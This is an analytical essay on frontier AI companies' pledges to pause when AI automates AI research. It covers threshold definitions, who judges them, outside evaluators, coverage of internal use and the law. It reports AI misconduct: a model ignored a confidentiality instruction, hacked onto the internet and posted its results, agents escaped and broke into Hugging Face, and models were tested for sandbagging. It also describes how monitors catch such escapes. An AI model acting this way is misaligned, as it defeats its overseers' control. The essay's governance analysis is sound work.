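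Anthropic is the only clear case of a company dropping a pause promise near an AI research threshold. It dropped the promise two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out the lower level, and nine months before announcing that it had met the remaining one. I think incentives better explain why it dropped the promise, while learning better explains much of the redrafting of the threshold. But one company's timing isn't enough evidence that companies generally drop pause promises as they near a threshold.

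A stronger test would compare commitments within the same revision, to see whether those about to take effect were weakened more than equally old ones that were still years away. Researchers would need to know when each company expected to reach its thresholds, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's next revision will help test the two explanations because the AI research threshold now applies. The incentive explanation will look stronger if Anthropic drops duties it has not yet fulfilled, such as logging all critical AI development, and the learning explanation will look stronger if it adds time-consuming duties.

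### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Zhu, a developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a "material modification", but the law does not define that term.

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They have five business days to send the update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

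These duties make it harder to replace a framework without anyone noticing, but they do not stop a company from weakening it. In terms of the earlier inequality, they raise the chance that outsiders notice a revision but add no penalty for what it contains. A company could satisfy both duties with a general explanation that omits many individual changes. Among the accounts Zhu studied, the strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

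Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Regulators and journalists could then ask about a dropped promise without first comparing two long documents, and a company that had improved its rules could prove it more easily. The list would still depend on the company's view of what is material, so a redline showing every edit should accompany it.

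Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for meeting its legal duties, dates from December 2025 and contains its own threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic changed that threshold on 8 June 2026 and again on 24 July, recording both changes in a changelog. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so nobody could compare the old threshold with the new one.

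## Who decides that the threshold has been crossed

Without changing its pledge, a company can avoid a pause by deciding that its models have not reached the threshold. For automated AI research, each company defines its own threshold, holds most of the evidence and makes the decision.

### How fast is too fast

OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". A model meets the "lagging indicator" if it produces a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example.

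Anthropic's current test requires only a twofold speed-up, and expected progress counts toward it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company has since revised, requires a substantial speed-up over historical rates but gives no figure.

A critique posted in May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI's fivefold test would come much too late. Suppose the pace jumps to five times normal and OpenAI waits six months to be sure. Its models will then have advanced by 5 × 6 = 30 months' worth of progress before the pledge takes effect. The critique calls this roughly three years, which is a little generous unless the pace also took some time to build up. If it rises steadily from 1 to 5 over *r* months and then stays there for *h* months, the total progress, in months at the 2024 pace, is

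$$P=3r+5h$$

because the average pace during the run-up is 3.

| Length of the run-up | Fivefold pace held for 3 months | Fivefold pace held for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months of progress | 30 months |
| 2 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | 51 months | 66 months |

The three-year figure therefore holds only if OpenAI reads "several months" as about six, the run-up is very short, and the pace stops rising at five times normal. The critique's author doubts that the pace would stop there. If it climbed steadily from five to ten times normal during the six months, those months alone would bring 45 months of progress.

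The estimate also assumes that the superhuman research agent does not appear first and that OpenAI waits for the months to pass before acting. The critique sets the agent indicator aside because a model better than the best human researchers would come too late to serve as a warning. Under the framework, models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level also need extra safeguards during development, so OpenAI could act sooner if it took its own forecasts seriously, though nobody outside the company could force it to make them.

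With a twofold speed-up, a lab that waited six months would lose only a year's worth of progress. But Anthropic, whose threshold comes earlier, has to delay only while it has a significant lead, whereas OpenAI has to halt at its threshold.

A lower threshold is also harder to measure. The critique cites an estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms improve from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range, so a twofold speed-up could easily go undetected. The critique concludes that even a fivefold speed-up might already be within the measurement error. The interval is too narrow to support that conclusion, although recent gains have come mostly from later stages of training, where measurement is worse.

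### What OpenAI's leaders can decide

OpenAI does not define a generation of progress or say how to compare one release with another. It also does not say what would make a research agent superhuman, and, as noted in the critique, the framework gives no benchmark for this.

The procedure for applying these terms leaves more room for judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before deployment and sets in advance the scores that would suggest it may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and can ask for deeper research. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board provides a real but internal check,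 since it can reverse the decision and one of its committees can review decisions and demand reports.

These tests are also poorly suited to the lagging indicator. They measure what a single model can do, so they cannot show that the company has been producing a generation every four weeks. Someone would have to track the pace of research across many models, and the framework does not assign that job to anyone.

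OpenAI also decides when a halt ends. Under its framework, it must halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so writing them down should not be enough. But the same leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That statement concerns autonomy, but people directing many AI agents might reach a fivefold pace with a human still in charge of every project, and this could count as Critical under the lagging indicator's wording. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also just judged, by its own metrics, that it had met its goal of an automated research intern.

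The May critique found that self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's published report on its tests of the model. Two outside bodies had tested the model's biological abilities and three its hacking abilities, among them American and British government institutes. Another group, Apollo, had checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. One card does not show a lasting practice, and OpenAI has released more capable models since. But the framework would permit the same gap again, because OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available.

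### When a rival goes ahead

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework is its competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI may lower the safeguards that it requires for that capability. It must meet these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
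- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The May critique calls the clause an escape hatch. Requiring public acknowledgement makes the clause harder to use quietly, and this would be the easiest condition for outsiders to check. The other conditions restrain OpenAI less than they seem to. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the requirement to be more protective. If the rival has already made the world more dangerous, OpenAI's own contribution looks smaller, so the condition about overall risk is easier to meet when the danger is greatest.

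The clause does not mention lifting a halt. But a halt at the Critical level depends on the standard for safeguards, so lowering the standard could end the halt sooner.

An honest company would find OpenAI's clause hard to invoke for automated research. The clause lets OpenAI relax only if a rival is careless, but a rival may keep its best model for internal use, and OpenAI could then hardly confirm rigorously what the model can do or how the rival protects it. Anthropic's condition is easier to meet, because its duty to delay lapses if it believes any rival has caught up, however careful that rival is.

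### Anthropic measures itself

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

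Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

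The index measures a share of the work, whereas Anthropic's pledge depends on speed. If *w* is the share of research time that each kind of work used to take, and *k* is how many times faster it now goes, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/k_i}$$

Suppose that the 26% of work that Claude leads now takes no time, that the 64% it collaborates on goes faster, and that the last 10% goes at its old pace. If collaboration makes people 1.2 times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.6 times as fast. If collaboration doubles their speed, research goes about 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of its threshold with the same index score.

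Its other estimates were close to the threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card did not claim a twofold speed-up or rule one out. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. Writing code 12 times as fast does not help much if the experiment still takes a week. The pace of progress had only about doubled, so the employees' answers are a poor guide to it.

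METR tried to measure the pace of progress from Anthropic's internal data. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to Mowshowitz, METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's overall estimate was that the pace had about doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

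The result depended partly on models the public had never seen. An earlier estimate in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone with only the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

The best estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, but the interval extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), notes that Anthropic's policy counts expected progress and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on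 10 November, four days after her post, it told them that it had.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, the cutoff date for its August risk report, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If they had, almost four months passed before Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

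METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February, and judged in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. These criticisms were about Anthropic's reasoning, and its conclusion could still have been right.

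### The developers' reply

Companies answer that only they can make these judgements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the leading companies. Even with the data, he said, it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster.

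The concern about rivals is reasonable, since a report meant to warn people about a race should not help anyone compete in it. Outsiders also lack an agreed measure of automated AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

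But outsiders lack the data largely because companies don't share it, which weakens the companies' argument. A company also knows its own finances best, yet investors still expect an outside auditor to examine its accounts. The developers' reply shows that insiders must supply the evidence, but not that they must also decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed international technical standards that would include common measurements of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. Governments would choose whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI says it does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. Companies might then measure progress in the same way, but each could still decide for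 itself whether it had crossed the threshold.

Epoch AI has suggested a standard list of research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the American database of occupations. If every company reported how much AI helped with tasks such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next", their figures would be easier to compare. Epoch does not claim that such a list would be enough to forecast automation.

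### Who else could decide

METR's autumn investigation is the best example so far of an outside check. It drew on scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithms, and around 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public.

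Anthropic used that right heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis bears on whether research will keep accelerating, so readers have to trust METR on one of the most important questions.

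METR could, however, "freely share" its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. This is encouraging for outside assessment, because a verdict on whether a company has crossed its threshold reveals few secrets, even if the evidence behind it has to stay private.

METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for research. It therefore has little money at stake but depends on the companies' cooperation. It reviewed Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and a company that disliked the result could decline another review. METR's conclusion also did not bind Anthropic, which kept the power to decide what its policy required.

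Evaluators who work inside a company permanently could notice a change sooner than a team that visits for 11 weeks. McCandlish says METR's investigation was separate from Anthropic's September 2026 promise to admit such evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but with less access than they promised. Protecting intellectual property is a plausible reason to hide the details of an algorithm, but an evaluator who could not see the scores of unreleased models could not judge whether a company had crossed the AI research threshold.

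Evaluators would need both access and the ability to publish a verdict that the company disliked. InfoCom reported in late September that there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent evaluation. Without one, two companies could both claim to have embedded evaluators while giving them quite different powers.

Another remedy is to tie the pledge to a public number. The May critique suggests halting when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is the critique's estimate of how long a good researcher would need, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, and the author hoped the threshold was still roughly two years away.

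Even this simple rule needs more definition, because a month is about 170 hours of work but about 730 hours on the clock. Counting working hours would bring the trigger forward by about two doublings, or seven months. Testers would also need tasks that take people two months, and they would have to measure how long people take to do them. The horizon measures a model's ability rather than the speed of research, so a company might double its pace with thousands of weaker agents and never set off the trigger.

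A trigger based on speed would need a rule for handling uncertainty. METR's interval ran from 1.5 to above two, so a rule requiring Anthropic to act once the upper end passed two would already have applied, while one based on the lower end would not. At present, uncertainty usually lets the company continue, so it benefits from leaving the measurement vague. Using the upper end would remove that benefit, though it would cause more false alarms.

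### How to find out whether companies are biased

Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, as one would expect from a company that would rather not reach its threshold. But people with much less to gain made a similar mistake. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts that extend a past trend will be too low when the trend accelerates.

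Companies also sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic's announcement in November is weaker evidence of candour, because it did the company little harm.

In a fair test for bias, a company and an outside evaluator would get the same data on the same day. Each would record an estimate before seeing the other's, and both would publish the results. If neither side were biased, the company's estimate should be the lower one about half the time. If the cases were also independent, it would be lower five times in a row only about 3% of the time. METR has reviewed Anthropic too few times for this calculation, and it read the company's account before giving its own.

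The evaluator might lean the other way, since people who study AI risk for a living may be quick to see it. Later data could help show whose judgment was closer to the truth. By mid-2027, for instance, researchers with access to Anthropic's records should be able to say much more confidently how fast the company was moving in July 2026.

A company like Anthropic has reason to impress investors with its speed and to play down that speed in risk reports. If it regularly gave investors higher estimates than it put in risk reports for the same months, that would be good evidence of bias, and an auditor could check for this without learning how the models work.

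## Whether the pledges cover a company's internal use of its models

If a pledge only stopped a company from selling a model, the company could keep the pledge without giving up much, even if it judged honestly whether the model had reached the AI research threshold. Automated AI research happens inside the company, so a model can help build its successor for a year before any customer uses it. Delaying the release might speed this work up, because the company could use chips for research that would otherwise have served customers.

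Outsiders learn little from a delayed release about whether a company is using its models for AI research. OpenAI counts holding back GPT-6.1 Astra among the ways it is pacing its development, but the delay doesn't show whether its researchers are using the model in the meantime.

Models can also do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents within days of each other that a pledge about release would not have prevented, because the public could not use the models involved. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, a model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

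### What each framework restricts

A pledge could stop a company from training a model, keeping its weights, using it for AI research or releasing it. A halt to training prevents a stronger model from appearing, but existing models can still improve the algorithms for the next training run. Deleting the weights ends every use of the model, while securing them only prevents theft. A ban on research use directly stops the model from helping to build its successors, though people could continue the research with older models. A ban on release protects the public from misuse but still lets the company use the model internally for AI research.

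The table shows what the frameworks require for each of these once a model reaches the AI research threshold. "Review" means the company must assess or report on the activity but may continue it. The last three rows are based on the texts in force in December 2025.

| Framework | Training | Keeping the weights | Use in internal research | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Delay, only while it has a significant lead | Security research; no general duty to delete | Review, through logging, monitoring and risk reports; delay only while it has a significant lead | Delay, only while it has a significant lead |
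| OpenAI, High level | No halt | Security controls | Review of significant internal agents | Safeguards first |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Halt until safeguards are adequate | Stronger security controls | Safeguards during development; use not separately addressed | Safeguards first |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | General conditions for halting | Added security | Review of large internal deployments | Safeguards first |
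| Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | General conditions for halting |

Google DeepMind announced the review of large internal deployments when it published version 3.0 in September 2025. None of the five has a plain rule that researchers must stop using a model once it reaches the threshold.

OpenAI comes closest to covering internal use. Its Preparedness Framework applies to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. But this coverage only requires a review, and what OpenAI must do next depends on the danger. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if using it internally has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguards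 listed for that level are security controls, which don't slow those researchers down.

For hacking, the High level also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". A model that was excellent at research but poor at hacking would not trigger that requirement. The framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model at the High level, which might partly address this omission.

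OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level. It does not specify whether researchers could still use the finished model to build a different one. The passage's heading mentions "internal use", but the text beneath it requires safeguards "during development". Letting the model keep working on its successor would defeat the purpose, since OpenAI says it fears that research at this level would move too fast for its oversight to follow. But OpenAI's leaders would decide how to interpret the requirement.

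Astra provided a partial test. The framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical, but OpenAI had not done so when Astra came up for a possible Critical rating. That possibility still changed how OpenAI handled the model internally. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all Astra activity involving tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical for hacking. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI can evidently restrict its own researchers' use of a model, but here it restricted where the model ran. A pause in automated research would have to restrict what the model worked on.

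Most of the other frameworks are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve developers it covered used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company could read such a phrase as either including or excluding internal research without breaking its pledge.

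### Reviews that begin after the work does

A review can prevent dangerous internal use only if it happens before that use begins. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outside testers had finished before a model went into broad internal use. One company said the testers had finished afterwards. Another gave only a partial yes, though it said that all outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (for example, whether a model can detect that it is being tested) had come before broad internal use.

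Anthropic's risk reports, such as the August one that METR reviewed, also describe models already in use. A report can inform a decision about the next model, but by the time it appears, the models it describes have had weeks to contribute to their successors.

OpenAI described a stricter order in its post of 18 November 2026. A model now passes through three stages, and needs a safety review to advance from one to the next:

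- Research, in which OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access.
- Internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work.
- External deployment, in which customers get it.

This puts a review before ordinary employees start using a model, which is an improvement on testing afterwards. But the model already gets some use during the research stage. If a sandboxed model could design experiments for its successor at that stage, some automated AI research would happen before the first review. A rule meant to stop automated research would have to specify which tasks a model may do in the sandbox.

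OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored, according to Help Net Security. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new system running, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI can then cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds, the Chinese technology site ITHome reports.

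These practices are serious protections against a model that misbehaves. But a model that obeyed every instruction while helping OpenAI do research five times as fast would not trigger any alarms, even though it could meet the framework's definition of Critical. OpenAI has also only described the practices in a blog post, not yet pledged to follow them. Unless the rewritten framework includes them, OpenAI could drop them without revising any formal commitment.

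### How much 14 days would slow the loop

Anthropic's 14-day rule is the only one of these measures aimed directly at the loop in which models work on their successors. Lotz reports that Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit. According to The Straits Times, Amodei also said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay would stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

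How much it slows research depends on how often new models arrive. Let *D* be the number of days between frontier models, *w* the wait, and *r* how many times faster research goes with the newest model than with the one before. Researchers fall back on the older model during the wait, so the company loses this share of its research progress:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{w}{D}\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

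Tech Trenches gives 22 September as the release date of Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a gap of 48 days. Release dates only roughly indicate when training ended, but they are a starting point. The values of *r* in the table are illustrative.

| Time between frontier models | New model makes research 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
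| 48 days | 5% of progress lost | 10% | 15% |
| 28 days | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| 14 days | 17% | 33% | 50% |

At the current pace, the rule is probably only a small burden on Anthropic. The burden would nearly double if a new generation arrived every four weeks, which is OpenAI's example of a Critical pace. If each generation took two weeks, researchers would always be one model behind.

The rule sensibly restrains Anthropic more as the loop speeds up. But this also makes it weak evidence of commitment today and tempting to drop later, because it restrained the company little when adopted and will restrain it more just when the company most wants to use its newest model. A promise to lengthen the wait as model generations get shorter would be more convincing, particularly if Anthropic published the schedule in advance. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would start to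 restrain the company much sooner.

### Where safety work ends

The wait does not apply to alignment, security or other safety work. Without this exemption, the wait would achieve much less, since its purpose is to give people time to test the new model and strengthen its safeguards. The new model may also be the best tool they have for finding security holes.

Safety work is hard to separate from work that speeds up AI research, because the same project often does both. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. A program that finds faults in training code might expose sabotage and also save the company weeks of failed runs. A researcher could honestly describe either project as safety work.

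Anthropic draws this line itself. One way to narrow the exemption would be to control who receives the new model's results as well as which jobs it is used for. Safety teams could use the model from the first day, but teams working on the next model would not receive code or findings from it until the fifteenth day. This would be awkward in a company where everyone shares the same code, and some safety fixes would need to go out at once. But an evaluator could check it more reliably than a researcher's intentions.

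The wait begins after training, so a company could weaken the rule by putting an unfinished version to work before training ends. The wait also applies to models that "advance the frontier". A cheaper version of an existing model might not count, although the company could speed up research by running many more copies of it. A company could do either without bad faith, because labs test unfinished versions anyway and have good commercial reasons to make models cheaper. An evaluator would therefore need to know which versions the rule covers before checking whether anyone broke it.

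### Could an outsider check the wait?

Outsiders cannot check the wait from the public record, but an evaluator with a complete log of every job that used the new model could do so without reading them all. Suppose a fraction *f* of the jobs labelled as safety work are really capabilities research. An evaluator who reads *n* jobs at random finds at least one of these with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

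If 5% of the jobs are mislabelled, an evaluator who reads 59 jobs has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% are mislabelled, the evaluator must read 299 for the same chance. A small team could do this in two weeks if the log is complete and the evaluator chooses the sample and can recognise capabilities research. An evaluator unsure about a job would also need to ask the person who ran it.

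In September, Amodei said that embedded evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors, announced on 16 November, shows that such access can fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITHome reports that OpenAI's employees may give internally deployed models access to Slack, so the models may have access to messages that the assessors cannot read.

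The assessors get useful material, including unreleased versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. One claim it will test is that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's report just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

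That last right is useful because readers can learn something from a refusal. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assignments on alignment, monitoring and training. None of the four organisations has the job of checking what research OpenAI's models do or how much they speed it up. To check the 14-day rule, an evaluator at Anthropic would need that assignment in writing, along with the job log.

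### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53 directly covers internal use. According to Transformer, a large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. It must also review whether its safeguards are adequate before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical wording.

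These laws require a review before extensive internal use, which several voluntary frameworks do not clearly promise. But the laws set no minimum standard for the review and do not forbid the use if the review goes badly. The term "catastrophic risk" also does not cover automated AI research well. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, the term includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Faster research is not such an incident, although it might make one more likely.

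OpenAI lists self-improvement in that document as a possible cause of losing control of a model. But its risk process applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. OpenAI may approve further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it will not deploy the model without more safeguards. How much that commitment restrains researchers depends on whether "deploy" includes their own use of the model.

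The European Union's Code of Practice seems to cover internal use mainly for models that a company also sells, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market. For those models, OpenAI says it will update its report to regulators if the way it builds the model into its own systems materially increases the risk. It also considers an update every six months, but does not think one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception could apply often when new models arrive every few weeks.

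Neither law appears to have produced a public account of how a developer uses its models in research. The laws have led OpenAI and Anthropic to publish compliance frameworks, and OpenAI says it also summarises its risk assessments in system cards. California's largest developers must send summaries of their internal risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. Transformer reports that a single science adviser at the governor's emergency office reviews the summaries. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said outsiders have no way to know what they contain.

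The rules for reporting incidents may not help much either. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought that even the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been reportable under the state laws. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

Starting in January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require companies to have outside auditors check whether they follow their own safety plans. The auditors will not judge whether a plan is good, so the law's effect on internal use will depend on what companies put in those plans. If Anthropic moved its 14-day wait into its plan, auditors would have to check it. As long as the rule stays in an essay, Anthropic can end its experiment with the wait without changing the plan.

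### Evidence that a pledge binds inside the company

The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a published pledge stopped a company's researchers from using a finished model they wanted to use. The 2026 cases come close. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI withdrew a model that its own staff relied on, then returned it to use after improving the safeguards. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Both decisions show that a company will sometimes hold back a useful model from its own staff. But OpenAI acted because its model had misbehaved, and no published rule about automated research required either decision.

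A block in the software would also be better evidence than an instruction to staff. Tech Trenches makes this point from experience with coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. If Anthropic's systems blocked capabilities jobs on a new model until the fifteenth day, the company could show an evaluator the blocked requests. Some blocked requests would be reassuring, because they would mean that researchers had tried to use the model and the block had worked. A log with none might mean that everyone had obeyed the rule or that nobody had switched on the block.

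An evaluator could also check the pattern of use. If the rule works, capabilities teams should not use a new model for the first 14 days, and their use should then jump. If safety teams seem to use the model far more in those 14 days than afterwards, some of that work may be capabilities research labelled as safety work. Safety teams might also just be testing heavily while the model is new, and the evaluator could find out which by reading a sample of the jobs.

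## Company plans to automate the research they promise to pause

Anthropic's 14-day wait interrupts work that the company otherwise wants to speed up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say AI already helps them build better AI, and they expect it to help more. Whether this contradicts their pledges depends on how much of the research each company intends to automate, and on what it would do if safeguards weren't ready in time.

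### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI has set dates for automating its research. In autumn 2025 Pachocki predicted that AI systems would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has reached the first goal by its own measurements. Its "research intern" is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

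By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code to complete a task. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth.

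eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might run for eight hours on something a person would finish in one. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

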